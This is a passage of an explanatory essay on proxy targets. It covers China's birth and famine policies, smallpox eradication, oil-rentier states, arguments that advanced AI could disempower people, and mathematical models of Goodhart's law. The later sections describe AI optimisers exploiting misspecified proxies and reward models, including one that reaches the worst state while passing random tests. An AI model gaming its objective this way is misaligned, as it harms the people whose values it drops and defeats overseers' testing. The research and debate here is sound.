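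From 1985, Yicheng county in Shanxi province allowed couples two children if they married late and waited several years between births. Its population grew no faster than the country's between the 1982 and 2000 censuses, and its ratio of boys to girls at birth stayed close to normal. It is only one county, but its results suggest that a milder rule than the one-child policy might have limited population growth about as well.

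Elsewhere the sex ratio at birth changed sharply. About 105 or 106 boys are normally born for every 100 girls. In China the figure rose to about 117 by 2000 and peaked at around 120 a few years later. Many parents wanted at least one son, partly because sons traditionally supported them in old age. The chance of having no son is about 12 percent for a couple with three children and 49 percent for a couple with one. When ultrasound scans became common in the 1980s, many couples used them to learn the sex of the fetus and had an abortion if it was a girl.

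In 2011, Hongbin Li, Junjian Yi and Junsen Zhang compared China's Han majority with ethnic minorities, who faced looser limits under the one-child policy. They estimated that the policy added 4.4 boys per 100 girls in the 1980s, most of that decade's increase in the ratio of boys to girls. But South Korea had a similar imbalance around 1990 without a one-child rule, so small families, a preference for sons and ultrasound can produce an imbalance without coercion.

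Some of the missing girls were alive but had not been reported. Yaojiang Shi and John Kennedy found in 2016 that the 2010 census counted about 4 million more 20-year-olds than the 1990 census had counted newborns, and that these extra people included about a million more women than men. Families had hidden daughters from officials and registered them later. Many millions of other missing girls were never born or died young.

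The policy also had some benefits. The anthropologist Vanessa Fong found that urban parents with a single daughter invested in her education as they might once have invested in a son's. But Mark Rosenzweig and Junsen Zhang, using data on twins, concluded in 2009 that smaller families had at most a modest effect on schooling.

China did not allow all couples to have a second child until 2016, although Chinese demographers had been petitioning for looser limits since 2004. Births rose briefly, then fell by half by 2023. Most couples no longer seemed to want large families, though decades of small families may have helped form that preference.

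### A free press and famine

In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen argued that a free press and political opposition help prevent famines. India was poor and had suffered serious droughts since independence in 1947, but it had avoided famine on anything like the Chinese scale. They reasoned that journalists report hunger early, opposition politicians attack the government for it, and leaders who face an election have to respond. Relief is usually affordable because a famine threatens only part of the population at once.

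They didn't conclude that India looked after its people better, because in the mid-1980s India's death rate was about 12 per 1,000 and China's was about 7. In India's population of 781 million, that difference amounted to 3.9 million extra deaths a year, so every eight years India lost as many people to ordinary poverty as China had lost in the famine. Newspapers report a sudden famine much more readily than they report children who are underfed every year.

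In 2002, Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found support for the argument by comparing Indian states. When harvests failed, states where more people read newspapers gave out more food. Those states may also have had better-educated voters or more capable officials, but the pattern is what Drèze and Sen would predict.

Olivier Rubin challenged the claim that democracy prevents famine, arguing in 2009 that famines had occurred under democratic rule in Bihar, India, in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005. Whether these were famines depends on how many deaths the definition requires, and none killed nearly as many people as China's famine. Alex de Waal argues that a free press helps only where voters and politicians already consider famine unforgivable. British officials in India also drew up famine relief rules in the 1880s, long before the country became a democracy.

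China's history shows that a country can prevent famine without a free press. The state kept control of the newspapers after 1961, but it took a smaller share of the harvest and imported grain, and the country has had no famine since. Press control best explains why relief came late. If newspapers had been free to print what provincial officials already knew in 1959, relief could have come a year or more earlier, before the worst of the deaths.

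### Whether more pressure always does more harm

The best evidence that higher targets cause harm comes from within the Great Leap Forward. The central government set different grain-yield targets for counties in different regions. Liu and Zhou (2017), in *Radical Target Setting and China’s Great Famine*, compared counties on either side of the boundaries between these regions. They found that a target one standard deviation higher led to 18 more deaths per 1,000 people in 1960. These counties had the same national leaders and the same press, so differences between political systems can't explain the result.

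The same campaign did more harm in some counties than in others. *Social Embeddedness, Local Officials and China's Great Famine* (Hu, Yao and You, 2023) found significantly fewer deaths in counties where the officials in charge came from the area. These officials were more flexible about collecting grain and spent more on relief. They probably knew more about conditions in the villages and cared more about the people who lived there.

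Poverty mattered too, because a richer country making the same mistakes would have had more to fall back on. By one estimate, China's income per head in 1957 was a quarter of the world average. Ó Gráda found that regional income and harvest size together explain about half of the variation in famine deaths, with more deaths in poorer regions. This is compatible with the finding that more people died where grain was plentiful, because a farming region can produce a lot of grain and have little other income.

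Researchers also study campaigns that end in disaster far more than ones that succeed. In the 1950s Mao's government ran forceful public health campaigns that nearly eliminated smallpox, plague and cholera. Those campaigns may have limited the death toll of the Great Leap famine, since unusually few of its victims died of infectious disease.

The global campaign against smallpox is the best-known success, and few public programmes have saved so many lives for so little money. In 1967, when the disease still infected 10 to 15 million people a year and killed around 2 million, the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified effort to eradicate it. The campaign cost about $300 million, and the last natural case was in Somalia in 1977.

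The historian Paul Greenough documented vaccinators in South Asia's smallpox eradication campaign in the 1970s who broke into homes at night and vaccinated people by force. House-to-house searches also took Indian health workers away from their other duties. Nothing suggests, however, that these harms came close to outweighing the campaign's benefits.

Unlike Mao, the leaders of the smallpox campaign sought out bad news. At first many countries focused on the number of people vaccinated, which officials could inflate. The campaign later shifted to finding every case and vaccinating everyone nearby. In India, local officials had been hiding outbreaks to avoid blame, and the first large searches in 1973 uncovered thousands of unreported cases. The campaign then offered cash to anyone who reported a new case, raised the reward as cases became rarer, and sent separate teams to recheck villages.

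Smallpox was also an unusually easy disease to eradicate. It caused a visible rash and had no animal host, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years. A WHO campaign to eradicate malaria, launched in 1955, had none of these advantages and failed. The smallpox campaign shows that intense pressure on one number can leave people much better off, but not that forceful campaigns usually succeed. Once the number of cases reached zero, governments could also stop routine vaccination, which had killed about one in a million people vaccinated for the first time.

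## Income that does not depend on the population

Besides killing people, China's famine left the government with less grain, because hungry farmers grew smaller harvests. Most governments would lose income if they neglected people that badly, because they tax what workers earn, and sick or illiterate workers earn less. Employers also need staff who can read, turn up and cooperate. This dependence is one explanation for why national income and welfare move together, because it gives even a selfish ruler a reason to pay for schools and clinics.

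Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments have served people partly because they needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. The paper cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that needing their populations had pushed states to become more responsive to them.

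If that is right, the link between income and welfare should weaken where few workers are needed to produce a government's income. Oil is the best-studied case. A few thousand people, many of them foreigners, can produce most of a small country's income. Political scientists call a country whose government relies largely on such income a rentier state.

### How oil changes a ruler's incentives

Oil can make schools a bad investment for a ruler if education also threatens his hold on power. Suppose he collects $500 million a year and can spend $100 million on schools that later bring in $120 million of extra taxes, for a profit of $20 million. Educated citizens may be better at organising against him, so suppose the schools also raise his chance of losing power, and with it a year's revenue, by one percentage point. That risk costs him $5 million on average, so the schools are still worth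 building. If oil raises his revenue to $5 billion, the same risk costs him $50 million on average, which is more than the schools' profit.

The same arithmetic can also work in people's favour. If free clinics make a revolution one percentage point less likely, they are worth $5 million to the poorer ruler and $50 million to the richer one. Oil could therefore lead a ruler to spend either less or more on his citizens, depending on whether he is more afraid of them being educated or being angry.

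### Equatorial Guinea and Oman

Equatorial Guinea, a small country in central Africa, is the usual example of oil income that didn't reach the population. The table compares it with three countries that had roughly similar incomes in 2010. The incomes and life expectancies are approximate, partly because estimates of Equatorial Guinea's population vary.

| Country | GDP per head | Life expectancy | Child deaths per 1,000 births |
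|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | $16,000 | 58 | 109 |
| Estonia | $15,000 | 76 | 5 |
| Slovakia | $17,000 | 75 | 7 |
| Oman | $20,000 | 76 | 9 |

GDP exaggerates how rich Equatorial Guinea's people were, because it includes profits that foreign oil companies took home. But the government's share was very large. According to Eibl and Hertog's *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), Equatorial Guinea and Oman had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person a year. Both countries were very poor in the 1970s, and each kept the same autocrat for decades. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's fell from 263 to 109, which was still above the average for sub-Saharan Africa.

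Oman had a head start because it began exporting oil in 1967, while Equatorial Guinea's boom came only in the mid-1990s. Even so, Equatorial Guinea's government had so much money that it could have prevented many more deaths in fifteen years. A small group around the president controlled the oil income, and the country had few public services apart from its security forces.

Eibl and Hertog think Oman's rulers were generous because they feared a rebellion that threatened to overthrow the monarchy in the 1960s and 1970s. The rulers used public services to win people over. Across many countries, oil states that faced this kind of threat had secondary school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil states that didn't. Health and education also became less unequal, though the results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist rebellions had no such effect, perhaps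 because public services do little to satisfy people who want their own country.

So Oman's rulers did depend on the population, but for their survival more than for their income.

### Oil money in Brazilian towns

Countries differ in so many ways that the effect of oil is hard to isolate. Caselli and Michaels (2013), in *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?*, avoided much of this problem by comparing places within Brazil. Brazilian law gives coastal towns a share of the royalties from the offshore oilfields opposite them. The state-controlled oil company runs the rigs far out at sea, with equipment and workers from elsewhere, so the oil brings a town government money without changing the local economy much.

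The economists compared 31 coastal areas that had only offshore oil with 156 that had no oil. In 1970, before companies had found most of the offshore oil, the two groups had similar schooling, literacy, housing and sanitation after adjusting for location. By 2000 the oil areas had considerably more public money. For each extra real (the Brazilian currency) of oil revenue, their local governments reported spending about 18 cents on housing and urban development, 14 on education, 13 on transport, 10 on health and 5 on payments to households.

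Caselli and Michaels then used census data and administrative records to check what people had received:

- **Housing and infrastructure.** Most measures showed no clear improvement. More people lived in slums, and there were slightly fewer paved roads. Rubbish collection reached more homes, but this gain disappeared when the economists compared changes over time.
- **Education.** An extra million reais in 2000 went with about three more teachers and two more classrooms in 2005, though this result also depended on the method.
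- **Health and welfare payments.** The main analysis found no significant increase in hospitals, clinics or payments to poor and unemployed people.
- **Household income.** Average income didn't rise. The poorest fifth of households gained about 10 cents per person for each extra real of revenue per person. If mayors had simply handed out the money equally, every household would have gained a full real per person.

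Some of the money probably went to corrupt officials. Mayors of places that produced a lot of oil were more likely to appear in news stories about corruption, and in 2008 senior officials in the largest oil-producing town were accused of diverting the equivalent of $140 million. The estimates depend heavily on a few towns with very large royalties, but the main conclusions held when the economists added places with onshore oil.

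These mayors had to win elections, but that was not enough to get the money spent well. Voters may not have known how much there was. In a survey in the largest oil-producing town, 66 percent of respondents underestimated its oil revenue.

The study doesn't clearly support the idea that governments neglect people they don't need to tax, because the oil towns didn't significantly reduce local taxes. Caselli and Michaels also cite research by Stephan Litschig, who found that extra money from Brazil's federal government, which doesn't come from local taxpayers either, did increase schooling. Secrecy may matter as much as the source of the income.

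### Norway and Botswana

Norway has saved much of its oil income in a public fund. According to Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays that compares AI to oil, the fund holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Norwegians are among the healthiest and best-educated people in the world. But the country was already a stable democracy with honest officials when companies found oil there in the 1960s. Oil supplies only about 30 percent of the government's revenue, so the state still needs productive taxpayers.

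Botswana was one of the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, shortly before geologists found large diamond deposits. The government took a half share in the main mining company and spent much of the income on roads, schools and clinics. For the next three decades Botswana's economy was among the fastest-growing in the world. HIV then cut life expectancy by more than ten years, but diamond income helped pay for a national programme of free treatment from 2002, and life expectancy recovered. Inequality and unemployment remain high.

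In 2003 the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson partly credited Botswana's older political traditions, under which chiefs had to consult public assemblies, for its success. The country has also held regular elections since independence, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed for 58 years. Botswana is good evidence that a country can use mineral wealth well without first being rich or having a large, experienced civil service.

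*Is progress inevitable*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, cites both countries as evidence that inclusive institutions are hard to destroy. It also says there are "basically no examples" of countries becoming less liberal after finding resources, which is an overstatement. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, although those that were already fairly democratic did not.

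### Whether oil does harm on average

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute even the average effect on democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they argue that a lasting feature of a country, such as its history, may explain both its reliance on oil and its lack of democracy. They therefore followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy.

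Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and found that this was true only until the 1970s. Before then, a few international companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments seized control of the industry in the 1970s. Haber and Menaldo had pointed out that most resource-rich countries became more democratic over time, but after 1980 countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers.

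The reply is convincing for the period since 1980. The timing fits the dependence explanation, because oil began to affect politics once oil revenue went to governments. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2013) also finds strong evidence that oil increases some kinds of corruption and, under certain conditions, makes civil war more likely in poorer countries.

The effect on health and education is less certain. According to Eibl and Hertog, most studies find that resource income makes them worse, but many of those studies compare oil states with other countries of the same GDP per head, as the table above does. This comparison is misleading because, without oil, Equatorial Guinea would probably have been as poor as its neighbours, not as rich as Slovakia. A few studies avoid this mistake and find that resources improve health and education on average.

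Both results can be true. A country might have a life expectancy of 55 years without oil and 60 with it, while other countries at its new income level reach 75. Oil would then have improved health, but by much less than the usual link between income and health predicts.

Economists also disagree about growth. *Resource curse in oil exporting countries* (2018), an OECD study of 24 oil exporters, finds that oil slows long-term growth and that good institutions don't prevent this. James (2014), in *The Resource Curse*, argues that resource-rich economies grow slowly mainly because the resource industry itself grows slowly. If oil is half of an economy and doesn't grow, while everything else grows by 4 percent, the whole economy grows by 2 percent even though oil hasn't harmed the rest.

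### If AI does the work

Kulveit and colleagues and Drago and Laine both argue that advanced AI could weaken governments' dependence on people much further than oil has. Their arguments differ in detail, but they share these steps:

1. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need their work, taxes and cooperation.
2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at nearly all work.
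3. Income goes to the owners of AI systems, and governments live on taxes from those owners instead of taxes on wages.
4. AI also does the work of police, soldiers and officials, so rulers can enforce their decisions without needing many people to obey.
5. Schools, clinics and good wages no longer pay for themselves, and people have less power to demand them.

In the earlier example, $100 million spent on schools brought in $120 million in taxes. If AI does most of the work and the graduates can't find well-paid jobs, that spending might bring in only $30 million. The schools would then lose money even if educated citizens posed no threat to the ruler. Oil only adds another source of income, whereas AI could also reduce what people can earn, so on this point the argument is stronger for AI than for oil.

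In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces and what the state does, and statistics on income and health could keep improving. In the more severe one, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs while the economy is still growing. Either outcome could occur even if every AI system had a correctly specified goal and did exactly what its owner asked.

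The evidence for the first step is mostly historical. The Independent Media Institute's *Vicious Cycles* (2026) describes a comparison, published in March 2026, of 40 past societies in Europe, Asia and the Americas. Whether a government relied on its citizens for revenue was one of the strongest predictors of whether a few people held most of the power. But rulers who already have great power may find it easier to seize mines and trade routes, so the causation could run in either direction. The study did not measure how healthy or well fed people were.

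Oil states are also useful evidence, but writers on AI sometimes exaggerate how badly these states have done. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

The prediction that AI will replace nearly all human work is harder to test in advance. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that workers have received around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. They expect AI to be different because it could also do the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into.

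A fall in workers' share of income wouldn't necessarily make them poorer. If an economy grows from $100 to $200 while the workers' share falls from 60 to 45 percent, they receive $90 instead of $60. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in twelve industrialised economies the share is above the level at which wages would be highest, so technology that reduced it somewhat would raise pay. Kulveit and colleagues also show a simple model in which wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation, so rising wages are weak evidence that the danger has passed.

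Governments may also struggle with lost tax revenue. European countries tax wages more heavily than capital, so their revenue falls when income shifts from workers to owners. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the European Union and finds that automating public services faster would make them cheaper but would still worsen budgets in all but two member states, if spending on those services keeps up with demand. The model leaves out job losses, which would worsen budgets further. As long as governments rely on taxing wages, they have a strong reason to protect jobs or tax capital more.

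*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that AI will increase production and tax revenue, which governments can spend on education and infrastructure that raise production further. That could well happen while AI helps people do their jobs, but education would add much less to production if AI did nearly all the work.

Nobody has directly tested whether governments neglect people once AI replaces their labour, because no country has automated enough work. The 2026 papers on tax revenue and wages examine parts of the argument, using models and data from economies that still depend on human labour.

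### Votes, redistribution and ownership

Voters could insist on a share of the new wealth. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a type of corporation for AI agents, responds to the worry about disempowerment by arguing that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI, and that governments can tax these corporations and redistribute the money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) surveys policies that could redistribute wealth at different stages, from AI as a tool to the automation of all essential work.

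Kulveit and colleagues reply that redistribution would make people dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Elections might continue while politicians left more and more decisions to AI systems that voters couldn't understand. Norway and Botswana are evidence that voters can keep control of wealth they didn't produce, at least where elections came before the wealth. Voters in Brazil's oil towns did much worse, perhaps because they didn't know how much money there was, so publishing accounts of AI income would matter a great deal.

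Elections may also work better when rulers fear what would happen without them. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) presents a model in which elites share just enough to prevent a revolution, and voting rights and welfare laws matter because they make it harder for elites to take back concessions once the threat has passed. It cites a study of Europe between 1820 and 1938 which found that governments extended the vote when revolution seemed more likely. Drago and Laine fear that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones would remove the threat of revolution. Oil states offer little evidence about this because their rulers still need human soldiers.

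Ownership might protect people better than welfare payments. If most citizens owned shares in AI companies, they would receive income without asking the government for it. *Resolving the automation paradox* warns of political instability if workers own little capital, and gives Norway's fund as a counterexample. But governments control public funds, and politicians can change the rules. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil savings since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the formula in state law would give.

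People may also resist long before they lose their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* for describing changes that reinforce one another while leaving out conflict and organised opposition, which could slow or reverse those changes. He thinks that just expecting very advanced AI could cause major upheaval. The criticism is fair, because people rarely lose their jobs and political power without resisting, but Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why resistance might fail. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend some of the money on influencing governments and public opinion.

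A strike works only while employers still need the strikers. For a similar reason, *Position* argues that governments should introduce taxes on AI now, while governments still depend on the people the taxes would benefit.

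## When maximising one value must lower the others

A ruler who depends on healthy taxpayers has a reason to pay for clinics even if he cares only about revenue. The fragility of value argument is about cases where no such incentive protects the values missing from a target. Several researchers have used mathematical models to work out when pushing a proxy as far as possible must make other things worse. Their answers differ mainly because they assume different reasons why the proxy doesn't perfectly match what people actually want.

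### A measure with random errors

In the simplest model, the proxy is the goal plus some error:

proxy = goal + error

Suppose the error is unrelated to the goal, so good options are as likely to be overrated as bad ones. Suppose also that the error and the goal both follow the normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes people's heights. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.8, an option that scores 2 standard deviations above average on the proxy will score, on average, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 standard deviations above average on the goal. For an option 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy, the expected goal score is 3.2 standard deviations above average.

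The goal keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy. Someone who picks the option with the highest score should expect a result slightly below that score, because part of the score was luck, but they still do better than someone who picks a lower-scoring option.

The correlation still shrinks. In this example it is 0.8 across all options, 0.41 among those more than 2 standard deviations above average on the proxy, and 0.33 among those more than 3 above. But the goal averages 1.9 standard deviations above its overall mean with the lower cutoff and 2.6 with the higher one. An official who checked only whether the two measures stayed correlated would think the proxy was failing, even though stricter selection was still improving the results.

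In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call Goodhart's law "benign" when, as selection gets stricter, the correlation between the measure and the goal falls towards zero but the goal still rises without limit. They prove that this can happen even if the error depends on the goal, as long as the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error.

### Rare but enormous errors

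The bell curve matters here because it makes extreme values rare. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, point out that among values at least 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than 1 percent reach 5. A very high score therefore usually comes from a fairly good option with a fairly lucky error, since an extremely good option or an extremely lucky error would be rarer.

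Other distributions are heavy-tailed, which means that extreme values are rare, but much less rare than on a bell curve. Some people are many thousands of times as rich as the average person, but nobody is ten times as tall. If errors are distributed like wealth, the options with the highest scores are mostly those with the biggest errors.

Suppose a health ministry ranks 100,000 clinics by a quality score. Their true quality follows a bell curve, and one point is one standard deviation. The scores are exactly right, except that a clerk has accidentally added 20 points to the scores of 100 random clinics.

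| The ministry picks clinics scoring above | Clinics picked | Their average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,950 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2,373 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 235 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 103 | 0.1 |

Moderate selection works well, but the strictest selection picks almost nothing except the clerk's mistakes, so quality falls back to average. Truly heavy-tailed errors come in every size, so an even higher cutoff would only select larger ones.

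Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version of this for errors that are independent of the goal. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the goal, the average goal value among the top-scoring options returns to the average for all options as the cutoff score rises. If the errors' tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value among the top-scoring options rises without limit.

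The altered answer sheets in Chicago had a similar effect, because a district that rewarded the largest score gains would often have rewarded cheating instead of better teaching.

The word "catastrophic" is misleading here. Thomas and Kwa explain that they mean a result no better than random, not unlimited harm. If the errors are independent, strict selection for a high score can be useless, but on average it can't do worse than a random pick. How bad a random pick is depends on the options. A random pick from ordinary government policies gives an ordinary policy, but a random pick from all physically possible arrangements of the world would almost certainly give one with nobody in it.

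Selecting on a measure can do worse than selecting at random only if the measure's errors depend on the goal. Suppose the worst-run clinics falsify their records the most. The top of the ranking would then be full of bad clinics, and a ministry that raised the bar would select even worse ones. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where the error tends to be larger when the goal is lower. In one version, doubling the bar eventually cuts the average goal to a quarter, and the goal approaches its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the goal can fall without limit even when the errors average zero at every level of the goal.

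Light-tailed errors are no guarantee either if they depend on the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the score is exact for very good and very bad options but has normal errors, with a standard deviation of 2, for options within one standard deviation of the average. About one option in 800 is then a middling one that scores above 6 by luck, while only one in a billion has a true value above 6. Nearly all the top scorers are therefore middling, however strict the selection.

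A critical review posted under Thomas and Kwa's essay makes a related objection. Smiles normally indicate happiness, but they would not in a world full of artificial smiling faces. The reviewer doubts that such errors behave at all like independent noise, and Thomas and Kwa themselves list independence as one of their two very strong assumptions.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, take these results as a reason to limit how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They argue convincingly that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can measure the tail of the error or find in advance the point where further optimisation starts to do harm. They also consider harm the plausible default, because a proxy leaves so many things unconstrained that could go wrong. This argument is weaker, since a tail that nobody can measure may still be light. Kwa and colleagues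 examined two reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although they expect the errors to depend on the goal.

### Four kinds of failure

Random error is one of four kinds of failure that Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish:

- Regressional: picking high scores also picks lucky errors.
- Extremal: at extreme values, the proxy and the goal may not be related in the way they were in the usual range.
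- Causal: raising the proxy may not raise the goal if something else produced their correlation, as with much of the link between schooling and health in Britain.
- Adversarial: people with other aims exploit the measure, like the teachers who changed answers in Chicago.

The fragility of value argument is mostly about extremal failure. A powerful system might use up land, energy or time that the values missing from its objective depend on, even if its measurements were perfectly accurate.

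### Values that compete for the same resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with several features, each of which people always want more of. Every feature uses limited resources, so lowering one always frees resources for the others. Each feature also has a lowest possible level. People give a machine a proxy that includes only some of the features, and the machine eventually raises that proxy as far as possible.

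If the world settles into a final state, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest level. Otherwise, the machine could lower a missing feature slightly, use the freed resources to raise a feature in the proxy and get a higher score, so it couldn't have reached the highest score yet.

Driving a missing feature to its lowest level doesn't have to be a disaster, because that level may not be very low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem assumes that a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, the total value can end up arbitrarily low if the minimum of a missing feature is low enough.

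The philosopher Sven Neth gives a simple example. Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, supposes that people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y, and that the total value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them as follows:

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

In the best possible state, x and y are both about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so a planner maximises happiness alone. The table follows a world that starts at (3, 3), assuming the planner never gives up more beauty than necessary.

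| Happiness (x) | Beauty (y) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

The planner improves things at first because the world starts with spare resources. Once those run out, every further gain in happiness lowers beauty, and by a growing amount. For each unit of happiness gained, beauty falls at a rate of 1.5 units at x = 3.58, 4 units at x = 4 and 19 units at the end. Most of the damage happens in the last stretch, where happiness rises by a quarter of a unit and beauty falls by two.

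If the same planner starts at (2, 2), which is worth 4, the world still ends at (4.25, 0), slightly better off than it started even though all the beauty is gone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition holds in this example, so Neth objects that we can't use it to predict whether maximising a proxy will leave people worse off than they are now. He also finds the condition too strict, because it rules out any scale of value with a lowest point, and proxies can obviously fail on such scales.

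He proposes two conditions instead:

- **Minimal Balance.** In every best possible state, at least one of the features missing from the proxy is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then can't lead to a best state.
- **Actual Balance.** Some missing feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than they are now.

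The example meets Minimal Balance from any starting point. It meets Actual Balance from (3, 3) but not from (2, 2). A world without beauty is worth at most 4.25, which is less than the 6 that people already have at (3, 3).

Actual Balance seems very plausible for the things people care about most. A country whose residents had no health or freedom at all would surely be worse than almost any existing country, however rich it was. Neth applies this reasoning to governments that care only about GDP. But his results cover where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there or whether the first fifty years would be good.

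How much people lose also depends on how values combine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a service that recommends videos and articles. The service affects advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of these four values can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero and the total value is their sum, the total is highest, at 20, when each is 5. Maximising a proxy that leaves out one of the four gives a total of 17.3. The total is 14.1 if the proxy leaves out two and 10 if it leaves out three.

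Forgetting one of the four values therefore leaves the total only 13 percent below its maximum. But if value were the product of the four instead of their sum, forgetting any one would reduce it to zero. The fragility of value argument depends on value being closer to a product, so that a world lacking one important thing is worth very little however much it has of the others. That is believable for freedom or consciousness, but less so for something like the variety of videos on a website.

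### A complete list with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that listing every value isn't enough to avoid these problems. It studies proxies that rise with everything people care about but trade the values off at the wrong rates.

A system that maximises such a proxy ends up on the frontier, the set of states where no value can rise unless another falls. But some points on the frontier may be terrible, and Cross and colleagues prove that, for any such point, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome at least as bad. In their example, a restaurant is run by an AI whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The AI might serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely.

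Neth's example can show how wrong the weights have to be. The true weights on happiness and beauty are equal. The table shows the outcome a planner reaches if the proxy gives happiness too much weight.

| Weight on happiness (beauty has weight 1) | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 3 | 3.91 | 2.32 | 6.23 |
| 9 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

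Tripling the weight on happiness reduces the value by only 6 percent, while a weight of 19 is as bad as leaving beauty out. The planner can make large mistakes here without much harm, because each further gain in happiness requires giving up so much more beauty that the planner stops early. With a flatter frontier, the same mistakes would push the world further towards one extreme.

More worryingly, Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can agree closely with human values almost everywhere and still lead to the worst possible state, however small the permitted disagreement. They build such a proxy by adding a narrow spike to the true values at the worst state, which gives that state the highest score. A test that samples states at random will almost never land on the spike, but a powerful enough optimiser will find it.

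This proves that such proxies exist, but not that anyone is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the proxy with the spike "not particularly natural". Estimating the danger would require knowing how often training produces each kind of proxy, which their model doesn't include. The proof does show that passing a test on typical cases can't guarantee safety.

### When pushing one value raises another

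The scarcity theorem assumes that lowering a value left out of the target always frees something that can be used to raise the target. This is often false, because two values may need the same input.

Suppose a school has 10 spare hours a week and its head cares only about maths. An hour of reading adds 2 points to maths, because pupils understand the questions better, and 2 points to science. An hour of maths drill adds 1 point to maths and nothing to science. The head will spend all 10 hours on reading, and science will rise by 20 points. Giving up those science points would not free any time that could raise maths. But if an hour of drill added 3 points to maths, the head would spend all 10 hours on drill and science would gain nothing.

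Real cases usually fall in between. If reading helps maths only for the first 6 hours, the head will spend 6 hours on reading and 4 on drill. Science then gains 12 points, even though the head is pushing maths as hard as possible. The value left out of the target ends up at whatever level raises the target most, which may be well above the minimum but well below what people would like.

Something similar happened with the teacher bonuses in India, which also raised science scores. A Chinese government that wanted only grain and knew the true size of the harvest would still have fed the farmers who grew it, but it would have had no such reason to feed villagers too old to work.

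Spare resources also let one value rise without lowering another, as when Neth's planner raised happiness from 3 to 3.58 without changing beauty. The Indian teachers had such slack, while Chinese villages in 1959 had none. To predict what pressure on a target will do, it therefore helps to know how close the school or country already is to the frontier. That can be hard to tell, because waste often goes unnoticed until someone has a reason to reduce it.

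The theorem also assumes that the machine pursues one fixed proxy until no further improvement is possible. Governments usually stop long before that, because voters object, money runs out or a minister loses interest. And they revise their targets, as South Carolina did repeatedly with its school ratings.

Laws and customs protect some values as well. If a law in Neth's example kept beauty from falling below 2, the planner would stop at happiness of 4, and a world that started at (3, 3) would end with the same total. A floor like this doesn't require anyone to know the right weights, but someone must think of the value that needs protecting and be able to measure it well enough to enforce the floor.

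Values compete for resources under some policies but not others, and few governments push a target to its maximum. The theorem therefore does not show that every target must damage whatever it leaves out, though good early results may not continue as pressure increases.

### Stopping short of the maximum

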